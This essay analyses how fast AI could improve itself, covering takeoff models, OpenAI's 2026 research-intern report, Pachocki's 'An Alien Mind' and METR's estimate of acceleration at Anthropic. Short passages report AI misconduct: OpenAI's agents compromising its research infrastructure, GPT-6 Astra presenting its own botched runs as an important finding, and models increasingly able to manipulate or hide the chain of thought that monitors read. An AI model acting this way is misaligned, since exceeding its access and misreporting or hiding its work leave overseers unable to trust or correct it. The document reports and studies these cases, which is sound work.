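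Some parts of the software can also hold back the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving algorithms that are easy to test, and some of those have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. Progress would probably come in what they call "growth spurts", accelerating until it reaches a part that AI can't improve or that has no room left. Early on, a growth spurt would be hard to tell from a takeoff.

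People could remain a bottleneck too. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in September 2026 that automating tasks isn't the same as automating the process they belong to. He expects people to give AI any task they understand well enough to specify, and to keep doing the essential work in between that is hard to specify. He cites software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster.

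This is a good reason to doubt that a system would be the fully automated researcher these models assume just because it completes the projects people give it. This objection matters less if a lab builds AI that needs no people, and Narayanan regards a fully closed loop as a different and more dangerous case.

### A large speedup without a runaway loop

Automation could make research much faster even if r is below 1, but that speedup happens once, whereas in a runaway loop each speedup leads to a bigger one.

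Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* shows how large the one-time gain might be. Here r covers only the thinking part of research. In the model, growth in computing power produces some initial software progress. The better software supplies more AI labour, which adds r times as much progress again, then a further r², and so on. If r is 0.5, the series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 2, so the loop makes software improve twice as fast. In general, the loop multiplies the speed by 1 ÷ (1 − r). Yudkowsky's nuclear chain reaction follows the same formula.

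The calculator assumes that computing power keeps growing at a steady rate. With Davidson's best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, AI as a whole improves about 2.1 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3).

Davidson was following up a point in Greenblatt's essay of 27 May 2026, *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*. According to an online summary of the essay, with r at 0.7 and no new chips, the first year after full automation would bring 3.5 years of progress. Greenblatt notes that the model behind these calculations jumps straight from no automation to full automation, when in practice weaker AIs would already have made many of the easy discoveries. He therefore also gives a lower figure of about 2.5 years of progress in the first year, measured against the AIs of eight months earlier.

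Greenblatt also looked at a run of the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of takeoff, that falls just short of a runaway loop. It produced a little over two years of progress in the first year. In that run, AI went from fully automating AI research to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task in slightly less than a year. So a short takeoff doesn't strictly require r above 1, though it may require AI that is already close to expert level when the speedup arrives. He adds that the number of chips may be growing more slowly by then, in which case each "year of progress" would be less than a year's progress today.

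One commenter thought there might be no speedup at all. Language models reason very quickly but acquire deep new skills only when a lab trains the next version, so an automated lab might still learn slowly. Another commenter replied that such AI would be automating perhaps 98% of research. The first answered that it would be doing all of the research, but not very fast. If the first commenter is right, OpenAI could fully meet its 2028 target and see little change in the pace of progress.

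### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden estimate how long any acceleration could last. They start from AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power fixed and assume that software produced half of recent AI progress. The outcome then depends on r, how much research speeds up at first, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

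Forethought considers an initial speedup of more than 3x likely, and thinks r is probably high enough to sustain the speedup until AI has made three years' worth of progress. Three years is the gap between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the models of early 2026. Fitting ten years of progress into one is plausible but unlikely, because software would have to become more than ten billion times as efficient and r would have to stay high enough for most of that gain. Fitting in 30 years would take either an implausibly large gain in efficiency or a new approach to AI that doesn't need one.

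Estimates of the distance to the limits are partly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden put the distance at 6 to 16 tenfold improvements, a total gain of between a million and ten million billion times. Tillman doubts one of the estimation methods, which relies on a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. Applied to the brain, the rule implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and spend a million years learning.

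### Generation time

In most of these models, software improves continuously, but a real lab designs an AI model, trains it and only then uses it to help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 28 August 2026) calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time" and argues that it matters more than how much each generation improves on the last.

The paper takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that need two years to double the speed of computers. On the faster computers they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years they have completed infinitely many doublings. The example favors a fast takeoff by assuming that no doubling takes more work than the last, which amounts to an infinitely large r. But infinitely many doublings fit into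 four years only because there is no minimum time for each. If every round of improvement took at least a month, at most 48 would fit into four years, and AI's ability would stay finite however much each round added.

The paper turns this into a theorem. Ability reaches infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Nobody expects a real quantity to reach infinity, but the theorem shows which obstacle an accelerating loop would meet first.

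A minimum generation time seems hard to avoid. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months, and the next generation of chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already listed training time as one of two main obstacles, along with the fixed supply of chips. It suggested that AI could find ways to train faster, although that would lower the minimum rather than remove it.

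If each doubling requires one new model and no lab can build a model in less than a month, then with r = 2 again, the time per doubling falls to one month by the fifth doubling and stays there. Software would then become about 4,000 times as efficient each year, a fast but finite rate.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a similar path plausible. On this path, progress begins at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the work, settles at a much faster steady rate, and finally levels off near some limit. The paper adds that even a constant tenfold speedup could be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade of progress.

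It also argues that a lab can't tell from a few months of data whether a runaway has begun. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks like the start of one, but AI could keep growing in that pattern forever without reaching infinity. The outcome depends on how far generation times can fall, so the paper suggests requiring labs to report them. METR's time horizon wouldn't show whether a runaway has begun, because it could become infinite if AI did every task of the kind METR tests without error, even if AI still lacked abilities that the tests don't cover.

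### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project combined many of these considerations in one simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 version, which has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, and the lab no longer needs its human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself until it becomes superintelligent or stalls for lack of chips.

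Research taste matters so much here because of the compute bottleneck. Once AI can write any code a lab wants almost instantly, writing it faster doesn't help much, because the lab has only so many chips for experiments. A researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, better taste alone makes each doubling of ability quicker than the last. This happens if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. The comparison is the same one r measures, except that the AI researchers get better instead of more numerous.

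In some simulations, superintelligence arrived within months of full automation, while in others progress fizzled out. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. His own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and automating the wider economy. Lifland was one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, whose scenario has a takeoff of about a year, but he thought a takeoff that short was less likely than not. The forecasters say that only some of their settings come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff speeds less than its dates for Automated Coder.

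The December version estimated that date by extending METR's trend in task length. But nobody knows what task length corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. By August 2026 the group had added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The forecasters liked the uplift method best, partly because they had a clearer idea of how much uplift Automated Coder would provide.

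The simplest version of the uplift method uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coding 2x as fast in August 2026, that Automated Coder would correspond to a 20x uplift, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. Subtracting one leaves only the extra speed from AI, since an uplift of 1x means no help. This extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Automated Coder would therefore arrive around May 2028.

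The result depends heavily on inputs from employee surveys and the forecasters' judgment. If the extra coding speed from AI (uplift minus one) doubled every three and a half months, Automated Coder would arrive in about 15 months. If AI were making coding only 1.2x as fast in August 2026, the extra speed would have to grow 95-fold, which would take 33 months at five months per doubling. The full model also lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more of the coding, and allows for changes in the growth of computing power and staff.

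On Kokotajlo's simple numbers, Automated Coder arrives in May 2028, two months after OpenAI's deadline for an automated researcher, even though Automated Coder needn't have the research taste to choose good projects. If those numbers are right, OpenAI could meet its target only with a system that still left some of the lab's coding to people.

The August version also made takeoff somewhat slower. Previously, when the simulated lab discovered a better algorithm, all its AI researchers benefited at once. A real lab would first have to train a new model with the algorithm, and the old models would keep working until then. The forecasters added this retraining time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Late in such a takeoff, discoveries could come faster than the lab could train models that use them, so training time would limit the speed of progress.

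One of the forecasters also adjusted the results by hand for things the model still leaves out. In a quarter of the simulations, the forecaster set a minimum of six months between Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top human experts, in case research involves unforeseen delays. The forecaster capped the length of many of the slower takeoffs, because AI that could speed up chip design and production would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely.

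## OpenAI reports its research intern, September 2026

All of these models depend on figures from inside a lab, and outsiders had few of those until Sunday, 6 September 2026. That day OpenAI announced that it had built its research intern on schedule, a system that by its own measurements could do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It also reported "strong progress" towards the automated AI researcher due in March 2028. The evidence was mostly about the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers had been using all year and how much that use had grown, rather than about a new product called an intern.

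### How much the agents work

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff, the best-known figure in the post. OpenAI calculated it by adding up how long the agents ran and counting every eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total had been below the staff's.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human research day measures how long the agents run. It doesn't count discoveries, successful experiments or better models, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead took it to mean that the agents produce more than three days of research output for each day a human works. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, noted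 that one agent running for 24 hours counts as three eight-hour workdays. OpenAI would therefore get almost the same figure if each researcher left one agent on around the clock. In practice, many researchers run several at once for part of the day, and OpenAI says a growing number run four or more.

Use of the agents is also uneven. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A fairly small group therefore probably accounts for much of the 3.1. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, so some of the light users may have less to delegate.

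Median spending rose from about $150 a day in early July to roughly $600 by late August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's description of OpenAI's chart. Willison (2026) guessed that staff had got access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, spending may have risen partly because the model was more expensive, and the amount of work staff delegated may have grown less than their spending.

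OpenAI also reported that its researchers were contributing code faster, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since it began tracking this in January 2025. The number rose as people adopted Codex, but OpenAI noted that it also had far more computing power than in 2025. At the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues collected for chips and staff, each researcher would have 10 to 65% more chips every year and could run more experiments even without help from AI.

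A drop in requests for human help may be better evidence. Researchers were posting fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI could tell, they hadn't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that used to hold office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. People are unlikely to stop asking their colleagues unless the agents' answers work. This suggests that agents have eased a bottleneck, though it doesn't show how much faster the whole lab moves.

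OpenAI didn't claim that overall research progress had kept pace with these numbers. It expects progress to lag behind them because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

### What the agents leave to people

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated at the start of the year, and since then agents have done much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

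Output is an imperfect measure of planning, because deciding to drop a project may take one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Those jobs need research taste, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle to AI designing its successors. So by OpenAI's own account, the agents had not taken over that part of research.

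OpenAI measured how often agents succeed by having an AI classifier judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably take. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several groups. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcomes it could establish, and excluded those the classifier marked as uncertain. It also dropped any point on the graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users.

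Dropping small samples is sensible, but excluding uncertain outcomes could distort the results. It is usually easier to tell whether a program runs than whether someone drew the right lesson from an experiment, so the success rates probably reflect performance on tasks with clear outcomes better than performance on research. Success rates can also rise without the agents improving, as researchers learn which tasks to delegate. On the other hand, OpenAI found that people were delegating longer and more complex tasks, which would push the rates down. It acknowledged that such measures are complex to develop and validate.

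The most important counter-evidence is that, over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. So even if the agents had succeeded every time, they would have finished fewer than half of these tasks unaided. The tasks also took at most one working day, while the definition of the intern mentions tasks of a few days. Some of the six months came before OpenAI's newest models, so the agents may have needed less help by September.

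Figures OpenAI released in November suggest it wasn't dramatically better. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. By METR's standard of succeeding half the time, agents working alone on OpenAI's research could handle tasks lasting a few hours at most.

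A system like this can still meet OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction and doesn't specify a success rate. People also sometimes intervene for reasons other than fixing a failure, such as to answer a question or change the request.

### OpenAI grading its own work

The technology site Gear Live complains in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) that OpenAI itself chose the target, defined it, measured it and announced the result. It accepts that the numbers are probably accurate, but points out that nobody outside OpenAI can check them.

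The criticism is correct, but it casts more doubt on OpenAI's claim to have met its target than on its data. OpenAI volunteered most of the evidence against its own claim, including the intervention rate and the warning about overall progress, which a company that wanted only to impress people would have left out. But it had never said what result would count as failure. It set no minimum for agent-workdays, success rates or speed of research, either in advance or in September. If the ratio had been 0.8 instead of 3.1, OpenAI could have made the same announcement. An independent auditor could confirm every figure in the post and still be unable to say whether OpenAI had met its target.

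A rougher test, which doesn't depend on OpenAI's definition, is whether researchers would rather have the AI than a human intern. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over an intern for most tasks. Brown isn't a neutral judge either, but researchers at other labs could make the same comparison. Gear Live thought the comparison with an intern was fair because human interns need supervision too.

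Gear Live would prefer to track whether better models start to arrive faster. This measure is closer to what people want to know, but a faster pace could also come from more chips, and a lab may delay a finished model for safety reasons. OpenAI says it wants common standards for measuring research acceleration and a legal requirement for AI companies to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. If those standards included thresholds set in advance, they would answer much of the criticism.

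### Whether the bar moved

Some of the changes in OpenAI's wording since October 2025 matter little. On OpenAI's livestream, Altman called the goal "an intern-level AI research assistant", so it was always going to work under somebody's direction. Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*, a news report based on Pachocki's March 2026 interview, later described a system that would solve small research problems by itself. That sounds more independent than the system OpenAI reported in September, but "by itself" was the reporter's phrase.

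The September definition states the length of the tasks more clearly than the original promise did, so the target became more demanding in that respect. It omits the large computing budget, but this didn't make the target easier to meet, because the budget was a resource to be used and not a result to be achieved.

Most importantly, the definition no longer includes acceleration. OpenAI still claims it, but says only that its findings fit many employees' impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, and gives no estimate of the speedup. The target has therefore changed from an effect on the lab to an ability of the system, which is easier to demonstrate.

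OpenAI probably still met the original target in a weak sense, since the support channel and the growth in spending would be hard to explain if the agents were useless. It hasn't shown that AI can reliably complete several days of research alone, or that the lab as a whole works at some multiple of its old speed. The post doesn't give the size of the speedup, which is the most important number for the takeoff dispute.

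### "An Alien Mind"

On the same day, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist that went much further than the report on the intern. Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results made him strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thought that if AI stayed on its present path, the next few years would probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the past three years, and that AI systems would increasingly drive their own development.

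*An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on LessWrong, summarises this as an expectation of recursive self-improvement within a few years. Pachocki's own essay is slightly more careful. It says that progress "could" continue that far and gives no date. Outsiders can't see the internal results he relies on, but he describes an earlier case in which he trusted such results. In mid-2023, more than a year before o1 came out, an internal project convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He was right, although people tend to write about their correct hunches more than their wrong ones.

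Pachocki credits most progress in AI to computing power. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries researchers make as they scale up, and says meaningful algorithmic progress tends to come with access to more computing power. He calls automated research a more dramatic way of turning computing power into intelligence.

If this is right, it supports the continuous-takeoff camp in two ways. First, progress would come from a long scaling-up whose results look fairly steady over several years, not from a missing ingredient of the kind Yudkowsky expected. Second, a lab that automated its research without getting more chips would have plenty of researchers but would lack the added computing power that has driven most discoveries so far. In the models' terms, r would be low when the number of chips is fixed. A correlation between algorithms and computing power can't prove this, because the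 labs with the most chips also tend to employ many of the best researchers. Pachocki also expects AI to improve the hardware it runs on, which would eventually loosen the limit.

Other parts of the essay fit the fast-takeoff view better. Pachocki writes that AI doesn't need to match people at everything to become very useful or very dangerous, only at enough things. So an AI that lacked some human skill wouldn't necessarily hold back a takeoff. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. But he also says that today's algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, which is closer to Reed's argument that automated research may leave some abilities behind.

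Pachocki's comments on monitoring are the strongest support for Yudkowsky. OpenAI checks for bad intentions mainly by reading a model's chain of thought. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing any reasoning down. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the world might get no clear warning because a hostile AI would hide its abilities. Pachocki doesn't say that any model has hidden its abilities, but he says the tool most likely to reveal it is getting weaker.

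OpenAI's plan nevertheless depends on a gradual takeoff. Pachocki wants to build an automated researcher and work with it on the alignment problem, while finding ways for people to stay involved. This requires a period when AI can help with alignment but is not yet too powerful to control. Christiano would expect such a period, but Yudkowsky thinks it may be very short or not exist.

The data on the intern also give each side some support. OpenAI described a lab in the stage of partial automation that Christiano expected. Yudkowsky's supporters could reply that spending by the median researcher roughly quadrupled within weeks. If Willison is right about the cause, one new model quickly changed how people worked, much as Yudkowsky said a small advance in technology could have a large effect. But the increase was in the use of agents, and nothing OpenAI published shows a matching increase in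 the pace of research.

Some readers treated the autumn's warnings as a victory for the people who had worried about AI. The LessWrong commentary quotes Seth Lazar, a former sceptic. Shortly before Pachocki's essay appeared, Lazar wrote that Cotra and others had been right about the risk of losing control of AI, and that people like him had been wrong. This is a serious concession, but it concerns the danger of AI rather than the speed of takeoff. Cotra had spoken for Christiano's side in 2021, so someone can agree with her without expecting a fast takeoff.

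### Slowing down by choice

Pachocki thinks a takeoff can run slower than the technology allows. He wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and wants governments or outside auditors to enforce those standards. According to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, OpenAI said in the 2025 livestream that one could imagine labs one day studying recursive self-improvement together before starting it.

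He also argues for continuing, on the grounds that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. Kahn calls this argument circular. It isn't quite, because if some developers won't stop, the others may need better defences whether or not they helped create the danger. But the argument weakens as more labs agree to slow down, so its strength depends on whether Pachocki gets the coordination he is asking for.

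OpenAI had already shown that a lab can slow some of its own work. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the GPUs assigned to such models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the total fell by only about 2%, by OpenAI's figures. A lab can therefore hold back its most capable model without slowing its research much overall. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, welcomed voluntary slowdowns but warned that it would be hard to rely on every company to slow down when necessary.

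## How much AI speeds up AI research: the measurements of 2026

OpenAI didn't say how much faster its research was going, but two months later METR, the group behind the task-length trend, published an estimate for Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing yet to an outside audit of whether AI is speeding up AI research, though Anthropic had the right to redact parts of it.

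### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the most detailed summary of the work. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

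METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. News reports tended to leave out the limit to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

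The published calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The LessWrong user dprkay, who redrew the graph, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR said this may be because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, or because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

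The case for a steeper trend also depends heavily on a few unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest class of model, with the same trend before and after. The unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits the data quite well. The difference matters because building a bigger model raises the score once, while a steeper trend keeps raising it.

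Readers can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

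METR's finding also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

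By early November, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. That is a reasonable reading of the 2x estimate, though the estimate covers well-specified tasks and the policy's threshold is for overall progress.

### From faster coding to faster progress

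METR's 2x figure describes how quickly the models improve. In surveys, researchers usually estimate how much AI helps with coding, or with their work in general. People often compare these numbers directly, but AI may help a lot with coding and still make the models improve only slightly faster.

Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so a week's work now takes 62.5% of a week, and the researcher is 1.6 times as productive. Research also needs computing power ("compute") to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, software progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast (1.6^0.55). If software produces only half of AI progress, with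 larger training runs producing the rest, AI as a whole improves about 1.15 times as fast.

Cotra did the calculation in the opposite direction, starting from METR's estimate that the pace of overall progress had doubled. Growth in training compute hadn't sped up, so software progress had to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to account for the whole increase. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If labour and compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

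| What speeds up | Starting from 4x faster coding | Working back from 2x faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4x | Unknown |
| All research labour | 1.6x | 4x to 9x |
| Software progress | 1.3x | 2x to 3x |
| AI progress overall | 1.15x | 2x |

Cotra thinks the current gain in labour may be nearer 10x, because Anthropic has already used up some of the easier discoveries at the faster pace. A 10x gain here means that each researcher does everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would help less, because they would get in one another's way. A 10x gain is a very large effect to infer from one benchmark index, and the method squares the speedup in software progress, which makes the result sensitive to small errors. If AI had made software progress only 1.5 times as fast, the same method would give 2.25x.

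Anthropic's staff reported a 4x gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model of April 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt interpreted this to mean that the company would be equally happy with no AI if all its technical staff worked four times as fast. He calculated that this would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. But he thought a 4x gain in this sense was very unlikely, and estimated the real gain at about 1.55x.

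METR's report surprised Greenblatt, who had expected progress to speed up by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Either Anthropic's researchers had gained far more from AI than he thought, or something other than AI labour had caused much of the acceleration.

### Why self-reports run high

Anthropic's staff reported a 4x gain in a spring survey. By November, as its models improved, the figure had risen to about 12x, according to informal reports that Cotra cites. If that applied to all research labour, it would be more than enough to explain a doubling of progress. But few people answered the spring survey, and it's unclear how they interpreted the question.

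Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes an internal survey about Mythos Preview in which one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Todd calculated that AI assistance probably hadn't sped up research enough to explain Mythos itself. This makes sense, because the researchers who built it were working with weaker models.

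In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of an earlier survey and said the results provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR had previously found that people have trouble estimating how much AI helps them, even when nobody is pushing them towards an answer.

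People can confuse saving time with adding value. Suppose an AI makes in one hour a set of charts that would have taken a researcher ten hours. If the researcher would otherwise have made only one chart, the AI has made the set ten times faster but added very little to the research. METR (2026) therefore asked about "speed" and "value" separately in a survey of AI users, defining value as whatever the respondent, their team or its leadership would find valuable.

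People also give AI the tasks it does best. METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. By this measure, the agent sped up tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. But people don't use a coding agent for the meetings, reading and decisions that fill the rest of the day, so their work as a whole sped up by less.

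Counting code causes a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, argued that standard economic models would still imply that researchers had become more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Kwa's assumption about quality is doubtful, because writing a long program now takes an engineer hardly more effort than writing a short one.

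Controlled experiments should avoid these problems, but their results depend on which developers agree to take part. METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. When METR began a second trial that August, many developers refused to join because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. The raw results showed a speedup of only 1.04x to 1.2x. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as unreliable and the estimates as probably too low, because the developers who benefit most from AI were the most likely to stay away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it had no good way to time developers who ran several agents at once.

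METR has since tried a design in which no one has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. This compares two models, so the speedup over working without AI could be much larger. However, the study was a pilot with a single task, and making a program run faster is the kind of measurable work that suits AI best.

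### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and called this substantially uncertain. Its reasons for the figure are redacted. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

The pace of benchmark progress has nearly doubled before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. So a steep rise like the one at Anthropic could come from a new training method, and the public scores don't show whether AI helped people find or carry out that method.

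Tadepalli also doubts the 80%. He argues that if AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI would then come from the extra chips, which he calculates brings AI's share below half. A rough check with the formula above gives a similar answer. If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

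His argument shows what Anthropic had reason to do, but outsiders can't confirm that the company did it. Partway through METR's visit, Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR's confidence about training compute only partly addresses Tadepalli's concern, which is about the chips used for experiments. If much of the speedup needed extra chips, improvements in software alone would sustain less of it, even if AI arguably deserves credit for making those chips worth buying.

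Some readers thought OpenAI's figures from November counted against METR's conclusion. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, pointed out that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI had nearly levelled off while the use of agents rose sharply. If AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, one would expect a visible effect at a competitor with similar models. This is weak evidence against METR's conclusion, because researchers can learn more from the same number of experiments if AI helps choose and check them.

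METR's staff found no AI that could make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers told them about "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. Whatever its size, the acceleration up to October came from people working with AI.

### Work that is hard to check

AI seems to help less where a researcher has to choose a question or decide what a result means. Epoch AI tested this on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the output by the standard it applies to employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They warned that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements,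 and a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

Checking AI-run research takes skill. In a pilot experiment on other models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and someone who read only the write-up could have believed it. According to the same report, Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

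Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious weakness in a system meant to judge its own research. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

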